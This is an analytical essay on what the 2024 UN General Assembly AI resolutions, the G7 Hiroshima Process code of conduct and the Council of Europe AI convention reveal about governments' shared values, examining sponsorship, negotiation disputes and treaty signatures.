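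China's and the United States' reasons for supporting each other's text are less clear. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) presented the July adoption as a moment of agreement. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American resolution as more general and his own as focused on capacity-building, and thanked the United States for its "positive role". He also said that American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI themselves.

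These polite explanations may well be true, but self-interest would have led both governments to the same decision. Developing countries hold most of the Assembly's seats, and Washington and Beijing both want their goodwill. Refusing to sponsor a text about helping them would have looked bad, while sponsoring a nonbinding one had almost no downside. Each draft also gave the other side something. The American text contained funding and technology transfer, and the Chinese text adopted the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" along with the references to human rights. Either a trade between rivals or negotiations between two governments that really do share some aims would produce texts like these, so the texts alone don't show which took place.

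### The dispute over a "non-discriminatory business environment"

One phrase is a better test, because the two governments disagreed about it in public as soon as they had agreed to it. In paragraph 6 of China's July resolution, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The same four adjectives had already appeared in paragraph 9 of the American text, where states only recognise a need for more collaboration to create such an environment.

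The United States had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. On 21 June 2024, ten days before the Assembly met, the US Treasury proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu raised these measures when he spoke to journalists about the resolution. According to China Daily, he said, "We don't think the actions taken by the US align with that principle", urged Washington to lift its sanctions, and warned that such measures could divide the world over AI standards and rules.

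The United States defends the controls on grounds of national security. Since both resolutions exclude military uses, it could argue that they do not cover a measure meant to keep chips from the Chinese military. It could also say that "non-discriminatory" forbids only arbitrary treatment, and that treating a military rival differently is not arbitrary. The preamble of the Chinese text also notes with concern that actions "inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development. China can read this as a criticism of American sanctions, while the United States can accept it because it considers its sanctions lawful.

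The United States and China agreed twice, in the same words, on a principle of fair treatment, but they disagree completely about whether US export controls on advanced chips violate it. The agreement is thin, because a company could not use either resolution to determine whether it would be fair to refuse to serve Chinese customers.

The dispute also bears on whether the agreement is a modus vivendi. Rawls's test was what a party would do if it became dominant, and the United States already dominates the design of advanced AI chips. It has used that position to hold back China, the one country it regards as an equal. That is a reason to doubt that Washington accepts non-discrimination as a moral principle that binds it whatever the balance of power. It is not conclusive, because a government can sincerely want most countries to have access to AI and still deny it to one that it fears. Nobody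 has been able to apply the test to China, which faced the restrictions and had good reason to praise open markets.

### Did all 193 members speak with one voice?

On the day of the March adoption, Thomas-Greenfield said all 193 members of the Assembly had "spoken in one voice". The Associated Press explained that adoption without a vote meant all of them supported the resolution. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) called the decision a "unanimous vote" and a rarity.

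According to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), Thomas-Greenfield introduced the draft, and a UN official read out the names of additional sponsors. The Assembly's president, Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, then asked, "May I take it that the Assembly decides to adopt" the draft, and the next line records its adoption. No other government spoke on the subject. The UN General Assembly's voting data for the resolution contains only the note "adopted without vote", with no list of countries.

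One government, Mexico, tried to explain its position on the AI text. The president, Francis, gave its delegate the floor after the Assembly had adopted its next resolution, on an International Year of Peace and Trust. When she said she wanted to speak about the AI text, he interrupted her because the Assembly had finished with that item. She replied, for the record, that Mexico had asked for the floor in time. He answered that, according to the advice he had received, the request came too late, and he did not change his decision.

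The official record therefore does not contain Mexico's views on the first UN resolution on AI. Those views may have been mild, since governments use these statements to regret that a text is too weak as well as to reject parts of it. But the claim that every member spoke with one voice is hard to reconcile with the chair's refusal to let one member speak for itself.

The only recorded reservation came from the sponsor, the United States. Several clauses in the resolution refer to the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that the United States understood this to mean "a voluntary basis", which would leave companies free to keep their technology. This matters to developing countries, many of which have long argued that richer states should do more to make technology available to them. Nobody contradicted her, and the July resolution uses the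 same phrase, but this does not show that poorer countries accepted her interpretation.

Her summary of the agreement was also stronger than the text. She told the Assembly that the draft "cements a global consensus" on the elements of safe AI, and that companies "must be responsible" when they design and launch new capabilities. In the text, the Assembly only "encourages" companies to obey the law and to act in line with existing UN principles on business and human rights. It also stresses in the preamble "the urgency of achieving global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so the governments that adopted the text were agreeing that they did not have that consensus yet.

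Most General Assembly resolutions pass without a vote, so it was not unusual for an AI resolution to do so, and a text can pass this way even if some governments dislike it. *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, the United Nations press summary of the July meeting, shows that the Assembly adopted three other texts without a vote on the same day as China's, including one that created a World Conjoined Twins Day. Before the Assembly adopted another, on a World Fair Play Day, the Russian delegate complained at length that Western countries and the International Olympic Committee were discriminating against Russian athletes. Russia still let the resolution pass. It plainly disagreed with the other members about what fair play required in the summer of 2024, but the official result is the same as if it had agreed.

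"All 193 members" also hides a problem with Afghanistan and Myanmar, which both sponsored the March resolution. The Taliban had taken over Afghanistan and the army had seized power in Myanmar in 2021, but the UN still seated diplomats from the governments they had overthrown. The two sponsorships therefore did not express the position of the people who controlled the police and the telephone networks.

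### How much co-sponsorship adds

Those who infer shared values from these texts can point to the number of sponsors rather than the lack of objections. A sponsor does more than fail to object, since it commits itself in public before anyone knows for certain that the text will pass unopposed. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki, Permanent Representative of Japan* (Yamazaki, 2024), Japan's ambassador welcomed the March resolution "wholeheartedly" as one of its first co-sponsors. He and the ambassadors of the Bahamas, Morocco, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom also joined Thomas-Greenfield at a news conference.

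The American resolution had 123 sponsors, including the United States, if Djibouti, North Macedonia and Sierra Leone, which appear on both of its official lists, are counted only once. The Associated Press reported 123 co-sponsors in addition to the United States. Press reports gave more than 140 sponsors for the Chinese resolution, and the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly official records, 78th session* (2024) lists 143. Of these states, 104 sponsored both resolutions, 19 only the American one and 39 only the Chinese one. The remaining 31 member states, including Mexico, sponsored neither. So 162 governments deliberately supported at least one text, which is considerably better evidence of acceptance than anything in the UNESCO adoption.

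Sponsorship is weaker evidence of why governments accepted the texts. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were among both the 55 first sponsors of the American draft and the 28 first sponsors of the Chinese one. The overlap grew to 104 because governments added their names later, often when the wording was already final. Joining at that stage requires no negotiation or change of policy, and it pleases a powerful country. UN practice also discourages sponsors from explaining how they read a text, so the more governments sponsor it, the fewer are in a position to state their doubts. For example, China, Egypt and Saudi Arabia all sponsored the paragraph on ceasing to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law, and none of them told the Assembly that day which systems it thought this covered.

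Diplomatic alignment probably helps explain why some governments sponsored only one text. India, Argentina and the Philippines sponsored only the American draft. India and the Philippines probably do not object to training and technology for developing countries, but both have territorial disputes with China. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had made closer relations with Washington a priority. Russia, Iran and Cuba, all under American sanctions, sponsored only the Chinese draft. They may have disliked the stronger human rights language in the American text, which would fit Russia's and Iran's behaviour at UNESCO, but they would probably not have sponsored an American draft whatever it contained.

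The 104 governments that sponsored both resolutions are the best evidence of shared values that the resolutions provide, because taking sides cannot explain their sponsorship. Most of them probably do want AI to be safe and want poorer countries to have a share of it. But a small state that depends on American aid and Chinese loans would have sponsored both even if it had no opinion about AI, and the lists of sponsors do not distinguish such states from those that support the resolutions' aims.

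## The G7 Hiroshima Process

In May 2023 the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part in meetings) met in Hiroshima and began negotiating how to govern generative AI. On 30 October 2023 they published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct with an action for each. Both are soft law, like the UNESCO and General Assembly texts, but far fewer governments wrote them, and their recommendations are aimed much more at companies than at states.

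### A code for developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for any organisation developing the most advanced AI systems, whether a company, university, charity or public body. Each organisation decides whether to follow it. Governments promise little in return beyond helping to develop ways of monitoring the code. They expect to write more detailed rules at home, and to do so "in different ways". The only sentence on what states must do restates their existing obligations under international human rights law.

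A government that endorses the code is therefore mostly agreeing about how others should behave, which is easy, especially for a country where nobody builds advanced AI.

The code's values are more openly political than those in the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions. Under the code, developers should respect democracy, due process and the rule of law as well as human rights, and should not build or deploy systems in ways that "undermine democratic values". The G7 could include democracy, which the resolutions leave out, because all seven members hold competitive elections. A draft that also needed support from China and Saudi Arabia probably could not have included it. However, the code does not define democratic values, so a company could not use it to determine whether a chatbot that writes persuasive messages for a political campaign undermines democracy or takes part in it.

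Several of the actions are more specific, and an engineer could start work on them without first debating what they mean. Under the first, developers should test a system before and during its deployment, in secure environments, with help from independent outsiders. The G7 lists dangers to look for, including whether a model makes it easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, whether it can find and exploit flaws in software, and whether it can copy itself. The sixth action covers the security of a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. Developers should protect these from their own employees as well as hackers. Under the seventh, the data attached to AI-generated content should identify the model or service that made it but need not identify the user.

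The code leaves the harder decisions to developers. Systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", but two companies could run the same weapons test, get the same result and disagree about whether to release the model. The ninth action, to prioritise AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change and health, is so loose that one medical project might satisfy it. The precise parts mostly cover safety procedures. Nearly everyone wants to keep nerve agents away from terrorists, so agreement to test models for this risk is weak evidence that people share values on more contentious matters. A developer deciding how its model should discuss blasphemy would find only general words in the code, such as "diversity" and "fairness".

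### How the Friends Group grew

From the beginning, the G7 intended the process to reach beyond its own members. In their October 2023 statement, the G7 leaders (2023) wrote that the process would serve "the common good worldwide" and told ministers to consult developing countries. On 2 May 2024, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in Paris at the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies. According to Newsday, he said that 49 countries and regions had signed up, but he did not name any.

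*Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and the European Union as members of the Friends Group in October 2025. Subtracting the countries that the ministry announced as later members leaves the EU and 48 countries at the launch. Of those countries, 36 belonged to the OECD and five more to the EU. The other seven were Argentina, India, Laos, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Brunei, Cambodia, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria and Viet Nam joined later in 2024, and Egypt, Indonesia and Malaysia joined in 2025.

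Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) confirms that the group had 66 members in March 2026. By August the ministry's list had grown to include the EU and 69 countries, a little over a third of the world's states, according to the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

Joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group appears to require very little. *Economic Diplomacy*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the members as countries and regions that "endorse the spirit of the process". That does not commit them to enact the code, or even to persuade companies to follow it. Japan may have had some say in who joined at the start, because an Emirati newspaper announced the UAE's membership under the headline *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (The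 National, 2024).

Members of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group have few obligations after joining. Thirty-four of the 66 attended the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, where the group announced a voluntary action plan of workshops, training and shared information (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Ministries or regulators from only four countries (Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand) are among the named leaders of the plan's projects. Most of the other leaders are companies and international organisations, and one is a preparatory school in South Korea.

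The October 2025 member list did not include China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa or Saudi Arabia. Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria were the only members among Africa's 54 countries. Brazil did attend the Tokyo meeting as an observer, which suggests some interest.

### What developers report

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code, and the OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organisations answer structured questions based on the code's eleven actions. They explain, for example, how they assess risks, what they do after an incident and what information they share with others. The OECD publishes the answers online, where anyone can compare them.

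Nineteen organisations had reported by April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The abstract of *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's review of the first reports, gives the number as 20, and the OECD's website now gives 25 for the whole first round. In May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler version of the reporting framework to attract smaller firms. 春夏冬 wrote that by 2 October the OECD had published reports from 31 organisations under the new version, including seven Japanese organisations, as many as in April 2025.

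These figures are lower than some publicity suggests. Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, citing Le Monde, reported in May 2026 that 56 new companies had joined the process, including Google and OpenAI. But those two had already reported a year earlier, and four months after the article, the OECD had published fewer than 56 reports. Some companies may have needed more time to report.

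The first 19 reports, summarised in the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, showed that companies' practices were similar in some areas and different in others. Every organisation said it used several layers of protection, such as secure testing environments and monitoring. Large companies tended to look for dangers to society, and small ones for problems in their own industry. Companies with consumer products often published detailed documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses tended to share such information privately with clients. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent. Watermarking and similar techniques were at an early stage and used mostly by a few large technology companies, although the code devotes a separate action to them.

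The organisations wrote all of this about themselves, and a company with careless testing has little reason to volunteer a report. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains that publication on the OECD's website is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

Filing a report still demands more than joining the Friends Group. Staff have to write down what the company does, and journalists or competitors can check it against what they know. The reports are therefore fairly good evidence that some leading developers accept similar procedures. They are weak evidence about the world as a whole, because the first 19 came from only seven countries: Canada, Germany, Israel, Japan, Romania, South Korea and the United States. Reporting is open to organizations worldwide, which fits the OECD's (2026) description of its system as "the only global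 framework" of its kind, but participation is not yet global.

### The G7 after the change of American policy

President Biden's administration helped to write the code, and President Trump's has had different priorities since January 2025. The United States is leaving UNESCO, but it did not leave the Hiroshima Process. At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" that was mainly about getting businesses to use AI. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, the leaders also planned to use the process "to foster trust".

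The emphasis had shifted further by 29 May 2026, when digital ministers from the G7 (2026), including the United States, met in Paris. They commended the revised reporting framework and welcomed the growth of the Friends Group. But they called for "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" rather than the code's "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The parts of their declaration about AI mention neither democracy nor human rights, and human rights appear only in the part on protecting children online. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the meeting followed months of negotiation, but not who asked for which words. The ministers may have thought that a reference to the Hiroshima Process covered the older principles. If the omission was deliberate, the G7 kept more of the reporting procedure than of the moral vocabulary after the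 change of government.

Two weeks later, the leaders' summit at Evian, France, exposed a disagreement about who should have access to the most advanced systems. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that shortly before the summit, Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models for national security reasons. Anthropic shut down two models worldwide, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). French President Macron called the American decision "a bad thing" in certain respects and said regulation had become imperative (Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models.

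China had accused the United States of breaking a shared principle of fair treatment in 2024. At Evian some of America's closest allies had a similar complaint, but the Hiroshima code, which covers how companies should build and release AI safely, had no rule they could appeal to. However, Bitter writes that the leaders accepted data sharing, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models.

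The digital ministers met again online on 20 October 2026. France, as chair, said in a statement that G7 members needed a coordinated approach to understanding the risks of advanced models, including loss of control, and to sharing information about incidents. It listed the Hiroshima reporting framework among the existing work they could use, and mentioned a new high-level coordinating group only as an option.

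### What agreement among friends can show

Agreement is better evidence of a government's values when that government might easily have refused. The G7 governments were unlikely to refuse, because they are allied democracies that were already moving in the same direction. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) found that their national policies fitted the code closely. The code therefore largely recorded an outlook these governments already shared, and it is not evidence of what people in Pakistan or Ethiopia think.

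The first members of the Friends Group add only a little evidence of worldwide consensus, because most of them came from the OECD or the EU. Nordot (2024) described the group at its launch as a framework of "like-minded nations". This was not entirely accurate, because the first 48 countries included Laos, a one-party state, and the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. Viet Nam, another one-party state, joined seven months later. These governments may care more about democratic values than their constitutions suggest, but more likely they did not think that supporting the "spirit" of a code for foreign companies committed them to democracy at home.

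Later members such as Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and Indonesia are more informative. They have different histories and interests from the G7, and they could have stayed out, as most countries did. A state has to act to join the Friends Group, whereas a state that stays silent in the General Assembly becomes part of the consensus. Joining is therefore closer to co-sponsoring a resolution than to letting one pass.

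Membership in the Friends Group can also bring benefits unrelated to values. In *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), a set of slides about the group's first meeting, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes such meetings as an opportunity to train officials from developing countries. At the second meeting, the World Bank announced an AI academy for poorer countries. In October 2025, eight members were in Southeast Asia, where Japan is a major donor and investor. A ministry there might join for the training and Japan's goodwill and give little thought to the principles.

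Staying out of the Friends Group doesn't show that a government rejects the code, either. China co-sponsored the American resolution of 2024, which shares much of the code's language. Its absence from the group probably has more to do with who runs the group than with what the code contains. Japan's minister for internal affairs, Hisayuki Fujii, does not seem to regard the values as universal yet. According to 春夏冬, he said at the October 2026 meeting that one contribution Japan could make was to use the Friends Group to share the G7's values globally.

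Supporters of the process can answer that worldwide assent matters less than what developers do. A small number of companies build the most advanced systems. If they test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, people are safer even in countries that have never endorsed the code, and more endorsements would not improve the test. Inflection AI, an American developer, supported the code in 2023 because it extended companies' White House commitments beyond the United States (*We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI). Habuka and Socol de la Osa want the G7 to go further, with a common vocabulary and common methods of managing risk, so that different countries' rules work together.

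This is a good argument for the code as a safety measure, although it would be stronger if Chinese developers took part. It is much less useful to a designer who wants to know what values a model should have. Two companies could disagree about what counts as unfair bias, and their detailed reports on how they test for it would fit the framework equally well.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a partner organisation of the Friends Group, doubts that voluntary commitments are enough even for safety. In June 2025, it urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law and to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Many of the convention's participants also belong to the Friends Group.

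## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among these texts. A government that joins it has to report on how it meets its obligations and may have to change its laws, so it has reason to contest clauses that it would have accepted in a recommendation. The convention is therefore the best available test of what governments accept when an agreement imposes obligations on them. The negotiators reduced those obligations considerably before they agreed. Even so, two years after the treaty opened for signature, only the European Union has ratified it.

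### Who negotiated it

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. One of its committees began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019, and another started work on the text in 2022. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the Council's 46 member states negotiated it alongside the EU and eleven other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

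The Committee of Ministers had opened the talks to outside states "sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe". An agreement among governments chosen for their shared values is poor evidence that the rest of the world holds those values. Their disagreements are more informative, because a principle they dispute is unlikely to have the support of all 193 UN members.

Those disagreements are hard to trace because the Council of Europe does not publish the positions that states take in treaty negotiations, as its staff confirmed in April 2025 to Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University. Stoyanova (2025) instead compared the negotiators' public drafts in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Hoxtell (2025) relied on interviews, leaks and press reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. The drafts show reliably what changed,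 but the accounts of who wanted each change depend on what unnamed participants chose to tell a researcher.

### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe (2024) treaty aims to make the design, use and retirement of AI systems "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Its first two general requirements are that parties have measures to keep AI consistent with their human rights obligations, and measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, such as independent courts. Parties must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

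Seven principles follow:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation

Nearly all of these also appear in the UNESCO and General Assembly texts. Most of the treaty's articles on them are a sentence or two long, and the explanatory report says the drafters kept them general on purpose.

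The articles on procedure are more definite. When an AI system could significantly affect human rights, authorities must have enough documentation for an affected person to contest a decision, and that person must be able to complain to a competent authority. Governments must have procedures for assessing and monitoring risks and, where appropriate, for testing systems before first use. Each party must set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining.

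No international court enforces the convention. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a government can leave by giving a little over three months' notice. The convention allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central governments lack authority over some of the subjects it covers. Governments that wanted other exceptions therefore had to get them written into the text.

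Stoyanova found that the first drafts, from 2022 and early 2023, gave people affected by AI specific rights, including access to records and review by a human. Most of these were gone by July 2023, but that month's draft still gave any person "the right to know" that they were dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, let them ask for a human instead. The final text requires governments only to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are notified, and it drops the option to ask for a human. UNESCO's negotiators had also replaced a right with weaker wording on a similar point, although their text was voluntary.

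### The dispute over private companies

The first drafts covered AI activities by both public bodies and companies. By June 2023 the United States had proposed that the treaty cover only activities by or on behalf of governments, and that each state decide whether to extend it to private companies. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) called this unusual, because states normally declare which parts of a treaty they are opting out of. An opt-in would spare a government the embarrassment of announcing that it was exempting its own companies.

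The EU wanted the opposite default, with companies covered unless a government opted out. The talks stalled at a meeting on 23–26 January 2024. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. On the second day of the meeting, the American software industry association SIIA (2024) wrote to the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, to oppose binding standards for private industry and warn against giving up American regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". According to Hoxtell, companies said little in the negotiations because they could see early on that the treaty would not affect them much.

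The compromise, Article 3(1)(b), requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from companies' use and development of AI in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each party must also declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell describes this as a victory for the opt-in side, and it mostly was. But the article requires more than the American proposal did, since no party may ignore private companies altogether. It may not require much more, because the explanatory report allows voluntary measures. A government could plausibly argue that it met the obligation by encouraging companies to follow the G7's code of conduct.

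American officials told Hoxtell that they could accept binding rules only on the public use of AI, because Congress had not yet decided how to regulate companies and the administration could not go beyond existing law. An official in that position could believe that a bank's lending algorithm should not discriminate and still refuse to promise a law against it. The dispute over binding rules for companies therefore does not show that Washington and Brussels hold different moral views about them, but it does show that the governments agreed on non-discrimination without agreeing on who must prevent discrimination. An engineer at a private company would need to know who has that responsibility.

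Over 90 civil society organisations called on the negotiators to regulate both companies and national security authorities, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI* (2024). ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to Council of Europe AI Convention negotiators* asked states to cover the public and private sectors equally. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024 but also regretted the imbalance between public and private actors, as Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reported. It recommended that member states choose to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratify it, according to DataGuidance's *International* (2024).

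### Three readings of one article

Only three signatories have declared how they will treat companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces their declarations.

When Norway signed in September 2024, it chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to the activities of private actors. It declared this in a single sentence, without adding conditions or citing any existing law as sufficient.

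The EU also chose to apply the principles and obligations to companies, but said it would do so through its AI Act, a June 2024 law that directly regulates companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. Other EU laws may help implement the treaty. In practice, a company in France or Poland should expect no obligations from the treaty beyond those already in EU law. Hoxtell writes that EU officials negotiated with this in mind. They could accept a looser treaty because it would not weaken the AI Act, and they hoped it would attract more countries.

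Ukraine chose the other option when it signed in May 2025. It declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" with respect to private entities, but did not specify any, such as a law, a code of conduct or an awareness campaign.

For companies, the same article has thus led to a direct commitment in Norway, a reference to a long and detailed statute in the EU, and an open-ended promise in Ukraine. The practical differences may be smaller than the wording suggests. Stoyanova considers the article's two options hard to tell apart, since both let governments decide what rules to make, and Ukraine could end up with stricter law than Norway.

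The other 18 signatories have not declared anything yet, and do not have to until they ratify. They include all five governments that reportedly threatened to stay out over this issue. The treaty let those five sign without stating a position on it, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they think companies owe people.

### National security and defence

The treaty does not cover national defence, an exclusion the drafters copied from the Council of Europe's founding statute. Under a separate exception, a party need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions.

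The United States had worked to exclude companies from the treaty's scope, but it wanted the treaty to cover national security. Hoxtell's interviewees said that American officials expected the treaty to become a global standard and wanted to prevent governments that violate human rights, most obviously China, from joining while exempting their security services. European governments objected. EU countries had just insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, arguing that the EU's own treaties leave it to national governments, and they gave the European Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. The United States eventually gave way.

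Neither the EU nor the United States consistently wanted the stronger treaty. Each accepted obligations where it already had rules or expected little difficulty, and resisted them where they would have limited its freedom. The EU had a law for companies, and the Biden administration had an executive order for federal agencies. This looks more like bargaining from existing positions than governments working out what their common values required. But those positions may themselves reflect values, since the EU chose to regulate its companies.

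The national security exception is narrower than the exclusion of defence. According to the explanatory report, the treaty still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. It also covers systems with both security and other uses when an authority uses them for a purpose other than security. The treaty does not appoint anyone to decide when national security is at stake. Britain's bulk interception of communications, which the European Court of Human Rights faulted in 2021, would probably fall within the exception. The court could still review such a programme under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the exception removes only the obligations created by the AI treaty.

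The old obligations are often harder to enforce in countries outside that court's jurisdiction. Israel signed the treaty on the first day, but Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, said it would not affect Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

### How much freedom governments kept

Most of the treaty's obligations are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that considers its existing laws sufficient can keep them and do nothing more. The explanatory report adds that measures may be non-binding, such as official guidance or circulars, and that the treaty creates no new human rights. Each party promises to apply the rights it already recognises to a new technology, and those rights can differ between countries.

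This freedom helped to attract signatories. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, especially welcomed the flexibility to adapt measures to each country's legal system while respecting universal standards, the news site Meta.mk reported. Hoxtell found that the European Commission and several EU countries, including Germany, France and Spain, had also preferred a treaty with wide membership over a more demanding one.

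The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, was part of the EU's delegation, but just before the last negotiating session he publicly warned that the draft could be "a missed opportunity" (EDPS, 2024). He thought its provisions were so general and largely declarative that countries would inevitably apply them differently. He was also deeply concerned that the draft contained no "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the treaty itself would prohibit. He pointed out that red lines had received very broad support in the committee that prepared for the negotiations, and that the Council of Europe had already banned human cloning in a protocol to another convention.

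The final treaty does not ban any specific use of AI either. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses that *it* considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a government that finds no such uses has no ban to consider.

In 2021, most of the same governments had accepted UNESCO's sentence that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Less than three years later, they negotiated the convention in a smaller and more like-minded group, but this text was binding, and it contains no such sentence. The omission is useful evidence of how far their agreement extended. In the preamble, they oppose the use of AI for repressive purposes, but only where it violates international human rights law, and the surveillance they mention is "arbitrary or unlawful".

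Governments may never have meant the UNESCO sentence seriously, or they may have meant it but been unable to agree on a legal definition, which a treaty needs and a recommendation does not. The second explanation fits the EU better, because its AI Act prohibits some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. Either way, the 2021 agreement had little substance.

Stoyanova is less pessimistic about general wording. She argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak, and that the treaty's principles can help courts develop human rights law on AI. The European Court of Human Rights often refers to other treaties when interpreting its own convention, so a vague article on transparency could gain a definite meaning case by case. This is a good reason not to dismiss the treaty. However, European judges would supply that meaning, so a designer would learn from it what European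 human rights law requires, rather than what Japan or Uruguay had in mind when they signed.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database lists 20 states and the EU as signatories. The Council of Europe (2026) gave the same total when Albania signed in June, and no country has signed since.

| Who could sign | Signed | Not signed |
|---|---|---|
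| The EU | Yes, for its 27 members | — |
| The 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Türkiye |
| The 11 other states that negotiated | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru |

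The 20 states make up about 10 per cent of the UN's 193 members. Adding the 27 EU countries, none of which has signed separately, brings the total to 47, or about 24 per cent. The American resolution of 2024 had 123 sponsors, far more than the number of governments that have signed the treaty.

No country in Africa, the Arab world, South Asia or Southeast Asia has signed the convention. Uruguay is the only signatory in Latin America. Large countries that have not signed include China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Russia. China and India alone have more than a third of the world's people.

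Not all of these absences are refusals. Until the treaty enters into force, only Council of Europe members and the governments that negotiated it can sign. After that, the Committee of Ministers can invite others, but only with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Kenya, for example, has not been able to sign. Six of the outside states that helped write the treaty, more than half of them, could have signed but have not done so yet. None of them has to give a reason, and some may simply be slow.

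Some states signed for reasons unrelated to AI. Seven of the 20 signatory states, including Ukraine, Moldova and Albania, are candidates to join the EU, and signing a treaty that the EU supports is an easy way to show that they belong in it. The pressure to sign cannot be overwhelming, since Serbia and Türkiye are also candidates and have not signed.

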